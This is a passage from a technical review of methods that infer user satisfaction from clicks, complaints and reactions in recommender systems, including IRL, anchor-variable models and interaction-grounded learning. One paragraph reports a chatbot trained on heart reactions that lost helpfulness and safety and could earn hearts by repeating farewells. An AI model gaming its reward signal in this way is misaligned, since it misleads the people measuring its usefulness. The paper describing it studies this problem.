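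Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphRAG-IRL*, measured how much a neural network improves on a linear reward. They fitted rewards to film ratings and to clicks on short videos, then tested how high each reward ranked the next item a user liked or clicked among 99 random others. Their measure, NDCG@10, is 1 if the right item comes first, 0.5 if third and 0 if below tenth. On films, a linear IRL reward scored 0.222, ordinary logistic regression 0.223, and a small neural network trained with the same IRL loss 0.237. On videos, the three scores were 0.300, 0.301 and 0.336.

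IRL with a linear reward brought no improvement, so the gain depended on the neural network. Liang and colleagues also ignore what follows each choice, which they note makes their loss identical to a standard ranking loss. Their reward predicts the next click or high rating well, but they tested it only on that task.

### Adversarial methods and the recommender's reward

Earlier neural methods trained two networks against each other. One, the policy, chooses items. The other, the discriminator, estimates whether a choice came from the policy or from an "expert" whose behaviour the policy should copy. The policy earns reward for choices that the discriminator attributes to the expert.

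This reward measures how far the policy is from the expert. Suppose the expert shows an item 60% of the time in some state and the policy shows it 20% of the time. When that item is shown, the best possible discriminator gives a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, that the expert chose it. Once the policy matches the expert, that probability is 50% for every item, so all items get the same reward.

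In *Generative Inverse Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Recommendation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2020) used this approach in a method called InvRec, which they describe as extracting a reward from users' behaviour. They tested it in a simulated shop, Virtual Taobao, which had no expert to copy, so they first trained another recommender in the simulator and used its choices as the expert behaviour. InvRec therefore learned a recommender's reward, which gives no new information about what shoppers want. It also added the simulator's reward for clicks to the discriminator's reward. In its best configuration, simulated shoppers clicked 64% of the items they saw.

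The successor paper, *Generative Adversarial Reward Learning for Generalized Behavior Tendency Inference* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2021), made training more stable and reused earlier choices to save data. It defines the expert as a policy that always produces the user's true behaviour, but in the shopping test the expert was again a pre-trained recommender. The paper's click rates for 36 combinations of settings are identical to those in the 2020 paper, so we can't tell from them whether the changes helped.

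The simulator also limits what such tests can establish. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) built the simulated customers in *Virtual-Taobao* by adversarial imitation of hundreds of millions of records from the real shop. They state that the real customers' reward function is unknown, and they trained the simulated customers to behave indistinguishably from real ones. A simulated customer can buy, turn the page or leave, but has no satisfaction for a method to recover.

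### One network for choices and rewards

Standard IRL is slow because every change to the reward requires a new calculation of the values $Q$ and $V$. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoided this with inverse soft Q-learning, which trains a single network to give $Q$ directly. The choice probabilities follow from $Q$ as before, and so does the reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

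In the earlier example of Ana's two screens, the first tutorial had a $Q$ of 2.35, and the screen after it had a $V$ of 1.39. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the tutorial's reward is 2.35 − 0.9 × 1.39, or 1.10, as before.

When the only data are old logs, the network maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a) - V(s)\big] - \frac{1}{4\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s'))^2\big]$$

where both averages run over the recorded choices. The first term is the log-probability of what people did, so maximising it alone would amount to imitation and, because of potential-based shaping, would leave the rewards undetermined. The second term settles them by penalising large rewards, with a smaller $\alpha$ giving a heavier penalty. Inverse soft Q-learning thus prefers small rewards among those that explain the behaviour. This makes the calculation work, but nobody has a reason to think that people's satisfaction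 is as small as possible.

The method does well where researchers can compare the learned rewards with the true ones. Garg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the two for a simulated hopping robot. But the demonstrations came from an expert, and Ana may not be an expert at using her feed. Garg and colleagues also warn that the learned rewards depend on how the environment responds to actions, which makes them hard to transfer. That is a drawback for a feed, where the recommender is meant to change.

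### MTRec and the user's "mental reward"

In *MTRec*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied inverse soft Q-learning to users instead of recommenders. Each state contains the user's history and the item on the screen, and the user's action is a positive or negative response, such as clicking or skipping. They call the reward a mental reward, meaning the private feeling of satisfaction that follows the action.

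Zhao and colleagues assume that this feeling affects later behaviour, so someone who clicks a news story and feels uncomfortable will probably avoid similar stories. They also assume that users act to maximise their accumulated mental reward, which allows IRL to infer that reward.

These assumptions are hard to reconcile in the paper's main example, a reader who clicks an attractive headline and then dislikes the article. IRL assumes that she knew what she would get. Suppose Ana sees two headlines in turn, skipping is worth 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. She opens the first article 60% of the time. She opens the second 50% of the time if she skipped the first or found it good, but only 10% of the time if the first disappointed her.

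The inferred reward for opening the first article is 0.41 if it was good and 0.93 if it was disappointing. The disappointing article wrongly scores higher because the model assumes Ana foresaw that it would put her off the next one and opened it anyway. Replacing the fixed value of skipping with a light version of IQ-Learn's penalty gives smaller rewards in the same order. The model does learn that she doesn't want a second such article, whose reward falls from 0 to −2.2.

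The same difficulty arises whenever people are finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives the example of a film recommender whose user is still discovering their own taste, and models the user as a learner whose choices improve over time. MTRec does not model this learning.

### Quantiles for a reward that varies

The same video may please Ana on Saturday and irritate her on Monday, so Zhao and colleagues model the mental reward as random. For each action, their network outputs ten numbers instead of one. These are meant to be quantiles of the action's value, where a quantile is the level that a given share of outcomes falls below. The average of the ten numbers serves as $Q$.

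Training uses the pinball loss, which penalises errors in one direction more than the other. For the 90% quantile, an estimate that is 1 too low adds 0.9 to the loss, and an estimate that is 1 too high adds 0.1. The total loss is lowest when nine in ten outcomes lie below the estimate.

This works well when the data include the outcomes, as when a reinforcement learning agent records the rewards it receives, but nobody records mental rewards. In MTRec's formulas, the probability that Ana clicks depends only on the average of the ten numbers. If the average is 1, all ten numbers could be 1, or half could be 5 and half −3, and the model would predict the same behaviour. We therefore can't infer from clicks how much her satisfaction varies. The quantiles may still make training more reliable, which experiments can test.

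### Adding the reward to an ordinary recommender

MTRec doesn't rank items by the learned reward, because Zhao and colleagues think its model of item features is too weak. They use it to adjust an existing recommender that predicts the probability $F$ of a positive response. Such a model normally minimises cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. MTRec adds an alignment loss:

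$$L = L_{\text{CE}} - \kappa\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,\text{click})\, F + r(s,\text{skip})\,(1 - F)\big]$$

The added term raises $F$ if clicking has a higher reward than skipping and lowers it otherwise. The weight $\kappa$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

Suppose users click one kind of video 60% of the time, but the reward model gives −0.3 for clicking and 0.1 for skipping. With $\kappa = 0.2$, the best value of $F$ is about 0.58 instead of 0.60. The video moves down slightly in the ranking, and $F$ is no longer purely a forecast of clicks. For recommenders that already use reinforcement learning, MTRec adds $\kappa$ times the mental reward to the existing reward.

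### Results on Amazon data

Zhao and colleagues first tested the method on Amazon reviews of books and electronics from 1996 to 2014. The positive action in this data is writing a review, so the recommender predicts whether a user will review a product, regardless of whether the review is favourable. Comparing the learned reward with Amazon's star ratings would have provided at least a rough check, but the paper reports no such comparison.

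They added the reward to eight existing recommenders. The table shows the electronics results for one of them, the Deep Interest Network (DIN), which gives more weight to the parts of a user's history that are relevant to the current item.

| Version of DIN | AUC | NCIS |
|---|---|---|
| Without a learned reward | 0.8523 | 0.6044 |
| With a reward from IQ-Learn | 0.8533 | 0.8168 |
| With MTRec's quantile reward | 0.8542 | 0.8728 |

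AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The improvement from 0.8523 to 0.8542 means the model orders about 19 more pairs in every 10,000 correctly.

The increase in normalised capped importance sampling (NCIS) looks far more impressive. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard version, which estimates from old logs how a new recommender would perform. It weights each logged recommendation by the probability that the new system would make it, divided by the probability that the old system made it. If the new system would show an item 20% of the time and the old one showed it 5% of the time, a click on it counts four times. A cap limits extreme weights, and dividing by the total weight compensates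 for the cap by assuming that the capped cases perform like the rest. Gilotte and colleagues warn that this assumption can be poor when groups of users differ.

MTRec's version is different:

$$\text{NCIS} = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i L_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}$$

$L_i$ is the length of user $i$'s recorded history. Apart from the cap, $\rho_i$ is the product of the probabilities that the model predicts for the items in that history, and it does not include the old system's probabilities. *PrefRec* (2022), an earlier paper on long-term engagement, weights sessions similarly. Zhao and colleagues also subtract the score of an untrained model.

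A model can raise this score without ranking items any better. Suppose one user has two recorded items and another has four. If the model predicts 0.5 for every item, the users' weights are 0.25 and 0.0625, and the score before subtraction is 2.4. If it predicts 0.9 for every item, the weights are 0.81 and about 0.66, and the score rises to 2.9, although the order of the items is the same. Because the alignment loss changes the predicted probabilities directly, some of the gain in NCIS may have come from this effect.

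AUC is the safer evidence. It improved for all eight recommenders on both sets of products, but the gains were small and the paper gives no margins of error for them. The evidence that quantiles help is weaker. MTRec had a higher AUC than the ordinary IQ-Learn reward in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and for DIN on electronics the ordinary reward alone produced about four-fifths of the gain in NCIS.

### Results in the simulated shop and on a live platform

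Zhao and colleagues next tested the mental reward in Virtual Taobao. They fitted it to 100,000 simulated sessions in which customers had clicked more than half of the items shown. They then added it to the reward of two standard reinforcement learning methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). They measured the click rate, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of items shown, with ten items on each page.

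| Method | Click rate without the mental reward | Click rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.5435 | 0.678 |
| SAC | 0.7055 | 0.909 |

These large gains show that the learned reward helps an algorithm find recommendations that simulated customers click, as expected of a reward fitted to sessions chosen for their many clicks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the reward carries information about users' real preferences, but the simulated customers only imitate clicking and buying. Shi and colleagues also found that a powerful algorithm can exploit errors in the simulator and then perform poorly in the real shop.

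The most important result is from a live test, in which Zhao and colleagues added the alignment loss to a recommender on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users. Over seven days, average viewing time was about 7% higher than with the original model, which predicted clicks rather than viewing time. This is a good reason for a team that wants longer viewing to try MTRec, although the test doesn't show whether training on viewing time directly would have done as well.

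The paper takes the increase as a sign that users were more satisfied. But viewing time measures engagement, so this interpretation assumes the link between engagement and value that the method was supposed to examine. In a seven-day test of viewing time, a shift towards moreish content would also have counted as a success, even if it left Ana worse off.

### Whether the reward measures satisfaction

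Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is "almost impossible" to evaluate the mental reward directly because they have no record of the real reward, so they check it indirectly in two ways.

In the Amazon book data, the average predicted reward falls over the first ten steps of users' histories. The paper suggests that people tire as they interact with the recommender. But each step is a book review, and a person's reviews may be months or years apart, so fatigue is an odd explanation. The average is also negative at every step. Taken literally, this means that the typical reviewer would have been better off with no mental reward at all, which suggests that the zero point has no psychological meaning.

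The other check looks at actions that users took despite a low predicted reward. Zhao and colleagues say these actions reveal a mismatch between behaviour and real preferences, and so indirectly support the model. Some of them may be clicks that users regretted, but others may be accidental taps or cases where the network's estimate is wrong.

Low rewards can also arise from the objective itself. Suppose 10% of readers open an article, the model's inputs don't distinguish them from other readers, and the interaction ends after that choice. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value MTRec uses, the objective is highest when opening has a reward of −1.16 and skipping has a reward of 0.13. Every reader who opened the article then gets a low reward, even if all of them loved it. In this one-step case, the rewards for the recorded choices must average zero, so some choices get negative rewards whenever others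 get positive ones.

Separating these explanations would require asking users about the same items. Zhao and colleagues plan large human studies for this purpose, but no paper published in 2026 appears to have compared an IRL reward with users' own reports. Some newer systems still define satisfaction through behaviour. *SaFRO* (2026), a method for short-video search, gives a search a satisfaction score of zero if the user rewrites the query, and otherwise bases the score on how soon the user returns. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) compares inferred reasons for satisfaction with the reasons searchers gave, but it concerns AI-written search summaries and doesn't use IRL.

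Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*. They gave a language model the browsing records of 46 Amazon shoppers, including the alternatives on each page, and had it infer what each person believed and valued. The shoppers had also answered surveys. On 12 statements about shopping, such as whether they do a lot of research before buying, the inferred answers differed from the shoppers' own by an average of 0.94 points on a five-point scale. The paper reports this as 76.6% accuracy, though an answer two points off counts as 50% accurate on that measure.

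Personality was much harder to infer. The average correlation with the shoppers' own answers was 0.10, with a margin of error that included zero, and giving everyone the group's average score would have produced smaller errors. Yet predictions of shoppers' next actions were exactly right 25.7% of the time with the inferred profiles, compared with 17.1% with profiles built from interviews and surveys. Chen, Lu and colleagues caution that this advantage may come partly from the format of the profiles, which describe specific shopping episodes, and doesn't show that the inferred profiles represent people more accurately.

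## Tying hidden value to a signal that can be trusted

IRL infers what people value from their choices, so a mistaken theory of how people choose produces a mistaken reward. A designer can instead pick one signal whose meaning seems clear, such as a complaint, and use it to interpret less clear ones. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) calls the clear signal an anchor variable and applies this approach at Twitter, where the anchor is a tap on "See less often" on a tweet. The designer assumes how the anchor relates to value and uses that assumption to infer how other behaviours relate to value.

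### From complaints to satisfaction

Suppose the regional newspaper adds a "see less often" button and shows an article to a large group of readers. Nobody who values the article presses the button, 10% of those who don't value it press it, and 4% of the whole group press it. Since that 4% is a tenth of the readers who don't value the article, 40% of the group don't value it and 60% do.

If only 5% of dissatisfied readers complain, the same 4% means that 80% of the group were dissatisfied and only 20% valued the article. The newspaper's log is identical in both cases. It doesn't contain the share of dissatisfied readers who complain, because nobody recorded which readers were dissatisfied.

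In general, let $a$ be the share of the group that presses the button, $d$ the share of dissatisfied readers who press it, and $s$ the share of satisfied readers who press it. The share $v$ who valued the article is

$$v = \frac{d - a}{d - s}$$

If 2% of satisfied readers also press the button, perhaps by accident, the first answer rises from 60% to 75%. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors in $a$ when complaints are rare. With $s = 0$, an error of 0.1 percentage points in $a$ moves the answer by one point if $d$ is 10%, but by 20 points if $d$ is 0.5%.

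The same calculation can show what other behaviour means. Suppose 1,000 readers see the article and 200 of them reply. Two of the repliers press the button, as do 38 of the other 800 readers. If 10% of dissatisfied readers press it, then 20 of the repliers were dissatisfied, as were 380 of the others. So 90% of the repliers valued the article, compared with 52.5% of the rest. A reply is therefore evidence of value, and nobody had to assume this in advance.

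### The latent variable model

Milli and colleagues treat value as a latent variable $V$, which is 1 if the user values the item and 0 otherwise. $A$ is the anchor, and $B$ is the list of all the other behaviours, each of which either happened or didn't. They want to find $P(V=1 \mid A, B)$, the probability that the user valued the item given everything they did. A platform could then use this probability in place of a weighted sum.

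The designer also draws a graph, called a Bayesian network, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. A variable's parents are the ones with arrows pointing to it. The method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

- Whatever else people have done, those who value the item press the button at a different rate from those who don't.
- Pressing the button doesn't affect any other behaviour in the graph. This is plausible if it is usually the last thing people do with an item.
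- Once somebody has pressed the button, the chance that they valued the item doesn't depend on the anchor's other parents, such as whether they clicked first.

For each combination of behaviours $b$, the log gives the two probabilities on the left of this equation:

$$\begin{pmatrix} P(b, A{=}0) \\ P(b, A{=}1) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} P(A{=}0 \mid b, V{=}0) & P(A{=}0 \mid b, V{=}1) \\ P(A{=}1 \mid b, V{=}0) & P(A{=}1 \mid b, V{=}1) \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} P(b, V{=}0) \\ P(b, V{=}1) \end{pmatrix}$$

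An analyst who knows the matrix can invert it to find the two unknown probabilities on the right. The first assumption guarantees that an inverse exists. If satisfied and dissatisfied people pressed the button equally often, the columns would be identical, and the presses would carry no information about value.

For the newspaper's repliers, the left side has entries 0.198 and 0.002, and the matrix has rows (0.9, 1) and (0.1, 0). The bottom row gives $P(b, V{=}0) = 0.002/0.1 = 0.02$, and the top row gives $P(b, V{=}1) = 0.198 - 0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.18$. So 0.18/0.198, or 91%, of the repliers who didn't press the button valued the article. By assumption, none of the repliers who pressed it valued the article.

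The log doesn't contain the matrix, but the other two assumptions help to fill it in. Because the button affects nothing else, the analyst only needs complaint rates for each combination of the anchor's parents, not of all behaviours. Under the third assumption, the analyst can calculate these rates from the overall share of items that people value, the share of button presses that come from satisfied people, and how often the anchor's other parents occur with and without value.

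### Twitter's notifications

Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of data on notifications that Twitter's machine-learning system sent to millions of users. For example, a user might be notified that several people had liked a tweet. Users could click a notification in the app's notifications tab or open it from the phone's home screen, then take actions such as replying, retweeting or watching a video. The "See less often" button was in the notifications tab.

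The researchers assumed that people valued half of the notifications and that nobody pressed "See less often" on one they valued. For each action, the table shows the model's probability that a person who took it valued the notification. The last column comes from a version of the graph without arrows from clicking and opening to the button.

| Behaviour | Full model | Without links from click and open to the button |
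|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification | 0.652 | 0.316 |
| Opening it from the home screen | 0.685 | 0.442 |
| Watching a video | 0.772 | 0.254 |
| Replying | 0.932 | 0.570 |
| Favouriting | 0.949 | 0.672 |
| Retweeting | 0.956 | 0.720 |
| Lingering over 20 seconds | 0.991 | 0.296 |
| Quoting the tweet | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the links, every behaviour except opting out of notifications raised the probability of value above the assumed 0.5, whereas most behaviours lowered it when the links were left out. Users could press the button without clicking first, but were more likely to press it after clicking, probably because they wanted to see the tweet before judging it.

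A made-up example shows why the links matter. Suppose 20% of people click a notification, and 70% of them value the tweet, compared with 45% of the people who don't click. Among people who don't value the tweet, 12% of clickers press the button, compared with 2% of non-clickers, for an average of 3.2%. This means 3.6% of all clickers press the button. A model without the link divides that figure by the average rate and estimates that 3.6/3.2, or 113%, of clickers don't value the tweet. Using the clickers' own rate gives the correct answer of 3.6/12, or 30%.

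Milli and colleagues got an impossible number like this one in the simplest graph they tried, where value was the only link between behaviours. The probability that someone who clicked had valued the tweet came out at −1.19, which they replaced with zero. This implies that people who clicked were about 4.4 times as likely as the average user to press "See less often". A more optimistic prior wouldn't have fixed the problem. If the researchers had assumed that people valued 90% of notifications, the probability for clicks would have been 0.56, which is possible, but a click would still have counted as evidence against value.

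The full model also captured a difference that a weighted sum would miss. When people opened a notification from the home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the probability of value rose to 0.906. When they clicked one in the notifications tab, a long stay barely changed the probability, which was 0.641. This makes sense because people in the tab were already using the app.

### What the researchers supplied

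The full model requires an estimate of how often people click on notifications they don't value. To get one, Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones that its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that people valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones, and that people who value a notification behave the same way whether it was random or chosen. The click rate on random notifications is then the click rate on notifications people don't value.

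It follows from their equations that the figure for clicks doesn't depend on the button at all. If people clicked at the same rate during the three days as they did on the algorithm's notifications, then

$$P(V{=}1 \mid \text{click}) = 1 - \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{\text{click rate on random notifications}}{\text{click rate on chosen notifications}}$$

A result of 0.652 means that people clicked random notifications about 70% as often as chosen ones. If the researchers had assumed that people value 20% of random notifications instead of none, the same click rates would have given about 0.75. An algorithm that had learned to attract clicks with teasing previews would also raise the figure, even if nobody got more value. Milli and colleagues make a similar point and call the comparison a heuristic that can give a rough estimate if used with care.

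The button does affect the figures for what people did after clicking or opening. The 0.932 for replies implies that repliers pressed "See less often" roughly a fifth as often as everyone who had clicked or opened. Repliers may have valued the tweet more, but they had also left the notifications tab, where the button is, and those who had vented in a reply may have felt no need to go back and complain. The model has no arrow from replying to the button, so it treats the lack of complaints as value. That may also explain why quoting a tweet scores a perfect 1.0, although people often quote tweets to mock them.

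The assumed 50% matters less for ranking, because changing it mainly rescales the results, as Milli and colleagues note. But because the share is assumed, the model can't show whether people value notifications in general. The analyst in the newspaper example used a known complaint rate to calculate that 60% of readers valued the article, whereas the researchers at Twitter assumed the share that people valued, which determined the complaint rate. A company deciding whether to send fewer notifications would need to know the real share.

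Milli and colleagues deliberately reported no engagement results, because their model is meant to measure something else. Of the five kinds of validity evidence they describe, they examined only whether the signals related to value and to each other as expected. They added the links from click and open after an earlier graph gave results they found unreasonable. This weakens the evidence, since the final results look sensible partly because the researchers kept revising the graph until they did.

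### Choosing an anchor and keeping it

A positive signal can also be an anchor, but Milli and colleagues rejected the obvious candidate, Twitter's favourite button, because people also use it to bookmark tweets or end conversations. *Choosing the Right Weights* applies a simplified version of the method to data on about 70 million shared links, using Facebook's "love" reaction as the anchor. It assigns a love a value of one and every other reaction a value equal to its correlation with loves.

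The best weight for a reaction is then proportional to this correlation divided by the variance of the platform's predictions. Suppose loves have a correlation of 1 and a variance of 4, while "wow" reactions have a correlation of 0.6 and a variance of 1. Wows get a weight of 0.6 and loves only 0.25, because the platform can predict wows much more reliably. So even a perfectly trusted signal may get a low weight if it is hard to predict.

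On the Facebook data, weights chosen this way produced more value than Facebook's own weights, which counted each emoji reaction as five likes. This result is partly circular, since the researchers also used the love reaction to measure value. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better sources, which is more convincing because fact-checkers and other experts supplied those ratings.

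Training a system to elicit a trusted signal can make that signal less trustworthy. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. Hearts seemed a good choice because their meaning was clear and people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active the following week. At first, a model trained to predict hearts also did well, with scores that correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts across ten versions of the chatbot.

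The researchers then gave the predicted hearts a weight of 0.3 in training, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Users gave 28% more hearts, but the chatbot's helpfulness and safety scores fell. Optimizing harder for hearts could also lead the chatbot to repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People had often used hearts to end a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot could get hearts by saying goodbye.

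The anchor model doesn't maximise the anchor directly, but it assumes that the anchor's relation to value stays fixed. A recommender trained on the model's output can change that relation. For example, the newspaper's feed might learn to favour articles that dissatisfied readers ignore rather than complain about. Complaints would then fall, and the model's estimate of value would rise.

### Letting people express satisfaction differently

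The Twitter model assigns the same meaning to a reply no matter who sends it. In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) argue that people communicate with recommenders in different ways. They cite research showing that older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones, and that men were more likely than women to leave dislikes on YouTube.

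In interaction-grounded learning (IGL), a system tries out actions, observes people's reactions and works out which reactions indicate a hidden reward. The original version assumed that everyone expresses satisfaction in the same way for all content. The personalised version, IGL-P, lets people differ but assumes that each person expresses satisfaction, indifference and dissatisfaction consistently across content. Once we know who Ana is and how satisfied she is, her reaction doesn't depend on which item she saw:

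$$P(y \mid x, a, r) = P(y \mid x, r)$$

Here $x$ is the user, $a$ the item, $y$ the reaction and $r$ the hidden satisfaction. If this is true, Ana's reaction can help us guess which item she saw only by helping us infer how satisfied she was.

Suppose the system shows Ana one of ten posts, chosen at random, and we must infer which one from her reaction. One would delight her, one would annoy her, and eight would leave her indifferent. She saves posts that delight her, skips quickly past posts that annoy her and otherwise scrolls on. Before she reacts, each post has a 10% chance of being the one shown. If she saves it, we know which one it was. If she scrolls on, it could be any of the eight that leave her indifferent, each with a probability of 12.5%, so we have learned very little.

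Ben has the same tastes as Ana but different habits. He replies to posts that delight him and saves the ones he is indifferent to, which he never reads. When Ben saves a post, it could be any of eight, so the method treats his saves as a sign of indifference. It assigns the same button opposite meanings for Ana and Ben without needing a description of their habits.

Maghakian and colleagues turn this into a rule by assuming that more than half of randomly chosen items leave the user indifferent, and that each of a user's reactions occurs in only one of the three states. If the user is indifferent, Bayes' rule then gives

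$$P(a \mid y, x) = \frac{P(r{=}0 \mid a, x)\, P(a \mid x)}{\sum_{a'} P(r{=}0 \mid a', x)\, P(a' \mid x)} \le 2\,P(a \mid x)$$

The denominator is the overall chance of indifference, which is more than one half, so dividing by it can at most double the item's original probability. So if a reaction more than doubles an item's probability, the user was not indifferent.

This rule can't distinguish delight from annoyance, since Ana's quick skip identifies a post just as clearly as her save does. The method therefore needs a definitely negative signal, such as a dislike, that satisfied people never give and dissatisfied people sometimes do. This signal is effectively an anchor, and it relies on the same assumption that Milli and colleagues made about "See less often".

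The full procedure repeats these steps:

1. The system shows the user one of $K$ items and records the reaction.
2. A model estimates, from the user's features and the reaction, the probability that this was the item shown. Its training gives more weight to items that the system rarely shows, to imitate a random choice among all $K$.
3. If the estimate is no more than $2/K$, the reward is 0.
4. If it is higher, the reward is $-1/\alpha$ when the reaction is a definite negative and 1 otherwise. Here $\alpha$ is the designer's estimate of how often dissatisfied people give the definite negative.
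5. A contextual bandit, which is a learning algorithm that chooses one item at a time and ignores later consequences, learns from the reward.

The value of $\alpha$ matters as much as the complaint rate did for the newspaper. Suppose ten people find a post annoying, and two give it a dislike while eight skip it. With the correct $\alpha$ of 0.2, each dislike scores −5 and each skip scores 1, for a total of −2. An ignored post scores 0, so the system learns to avoid the annoying one. If the designer sets $\alpha$ at 0.4, each dislike scores only −2.5 and the total becomes +3, so the system promotes the annoying post.

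### How well IGL-P has worked

Maghakian and colleagues first checked that the method could learn when users mean opposite things by the same word. They simulated 100 users who responded with 100 different words. Half the words meant "good" and half meant "bad", but these meanings were reversed for half of the users. The model correctly separated both the users and the words into two groups.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, a workshop paper, used another simulation to show why three states are necessary. A version with two states, satisfied and not satisfied, alternated between pleasing users and annoying them, because both produced unusual reactions. The three-state version learned to please users even when they expressed 80% of their dissatisfaction by skipping and 20% by disliking. It took longer to learn this when dislikes were rarer.

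In a simulation of news recommendation, Maghakian and colleagues used posts and reaction counts from five American news outlets' Facebook pages in 2016. They compared IGL-P with systems that maximised comments or emoji reactions, two signals that Facebook had emphasised at different times. Maximising comments increased dissatisfaction among readers of three of the outlets. Maximising emoji reactions also maximised dissatisfaction among CBS and CNN readers, who often used emojis to express displeasure. IGL-P did well for all five groups. But the researchers had constructed the readers' satisfaction from the reaction data, and the simulated readers reacted with fixed probabilities that depended only on their group and their satisfaction, so the method's main assumption was true by design.

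The real-world test used an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users. Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction* identifies it as Windows Spotlight. The table gives results relative to the existing system, which used a reward that engineers had designed by hand, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Version | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGL-P with three states | 1.07 (1.00–1.15) | 1.03 (0.99–1.05) | 1.07 (0.75–1.27) |
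| IGL-P with two states | 1.01 (0.93–1.09) | 0.95 (0.91–0.99) | 1.34 (1.14–1.56) |

The two-state version received a third more dislikes, as the simulation had suggested it might. The intervals better support the research paper's description of IGL-P and the hand-made reward as equivalent than Microsoft Research's statement that IGL-P outperformed it. Matching a carefully tuned reward without having to design one could still save a team a lot of work. In data from other dates, the three-state version also received about 30% fewer dislikes than a system trained only on clicks.

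These results don't show that people were more satisfied, because the test measured only clicks, likes and dislikes. They also provide little evidence about individual habits, because each user in the evaluations gave feedback only once. The model had to learn from people with similar features, so it could learn how people like Ana usually react, but not Ana's own habits.

The rule jumps from 0 to 1 when an item's probability passes twice its original value, so a tiny estimation error can change the reward completely. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) replaced the jump with a gradual slope. It proved that, under assumptions like those of IGL-P, the system's total shortfall against the best policy over $T$ interactions grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$. The upper bound on the average shortfall per interaction therefore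 roughly halves when the number of interactions grows eightfold.

In one experiment, the system had to recognise handwritten digits without ever seeing a correct answer. After each guess, it saw an image of the digit one above the correct one if it was right, or one below if it was wrong. It reached 90.3% accuracy with the slope and 89.4% with the jump, a difference well within the variation between runs.

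*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several steps, with feedback only at the end. In a test on restaurant and film bookings, the system learned to ask the right question and make the right booking, with an average reward of 0.95 out of 1. This setup suits a booking better than an evening of videos, because satisfaction with a booking depends mostly on the final result, while every video can add or subtract value.

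### Where each assumption fails

The two approaches ask the designer for similar things:

| What the designer must settle | Anchor model at Twitter | IGL-P |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted signal | Nobody presses "See less often" on something they value | Satisfied people never give the definite negative |
| The meaning of other signals | A graph shows which behaviours affect which | Each person reacts consistently across content |
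| How common value is | People value half of the notifications | Most random items leave people indifferent |
| How often dissatisfied people complain | The assumed share of value and the comparison with random notifications determine it | The designer sets $\alpha$ |

Both would go wrong if people used the negative button for something else, as some do. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin and found that people deliberately use their reactions to steer the feed. Their example is Ariela, a design student who taps "Not interested" on some posts to break up a repetitive feed and quickly skips videos of a kind she normally enjoys. Her taps would violate the assumption about the trusted signal, and her skips would violate IGL-P's consistency assumption, because she reacts to the same kind of video differently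 depending on what she wants to see next.

The anchor model can misjudge satisfaction when some groups complain more readily than others. Suppose 40% of men and 40% of women dislike what they see, but 10% of the dissatisfied men complain and 5% of the dissatisfied women do. A model that assumes 10% of all dissatisfied users complain estimates that 60% of the men and 80% of the women are satisfied. IGL-P can learn that men and women use other reactions differently, but it also uses a single $\alpha$, so a difference in how readily they complain can still distort the result.

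IGL-P is more vulnerable when people react differently to different kinds of content, and Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that they do. Suppose two of Ana's ten posts are recipes, and she saves every recipe out of habit, whether or not it interests her. A save then raises the probability that the post was a particular one of those recipes from 10% to 50%, so IGL-P gives each recipe a reward of 1 and fills her feed with recipes. The anchor model could avoid this mistake if Ana complained about the boring recipes at the usual rate, since the complaints would show that many of her saves didn't reflect interest.

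IGL-P can also assign the wrong rewards when the selection of items is good. Suppose Ana likes six of ten songs in a playlist and is indifferent to the other four. If she reacts happily, each of the six has a 17% probability of being the song she heard. That is below the 20% threshold, so they get a reward of 0. If she reacts with indifference, each of the other four has a 25% probability, so they get a reward of 1 and IGL-P favours them over the songs she likes.

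If Ana feels the same about every item, her reactions can't show whether all of them are good or all are bad. The 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues handles such cases by requiring the designer to know the reward in advance. That requirement is reasonable when a chatbot can only answer "I don't know", but it is harder to meet for a feed, where the designer would have to decide whether an evening of similar clips was pleasant or a waste of time.

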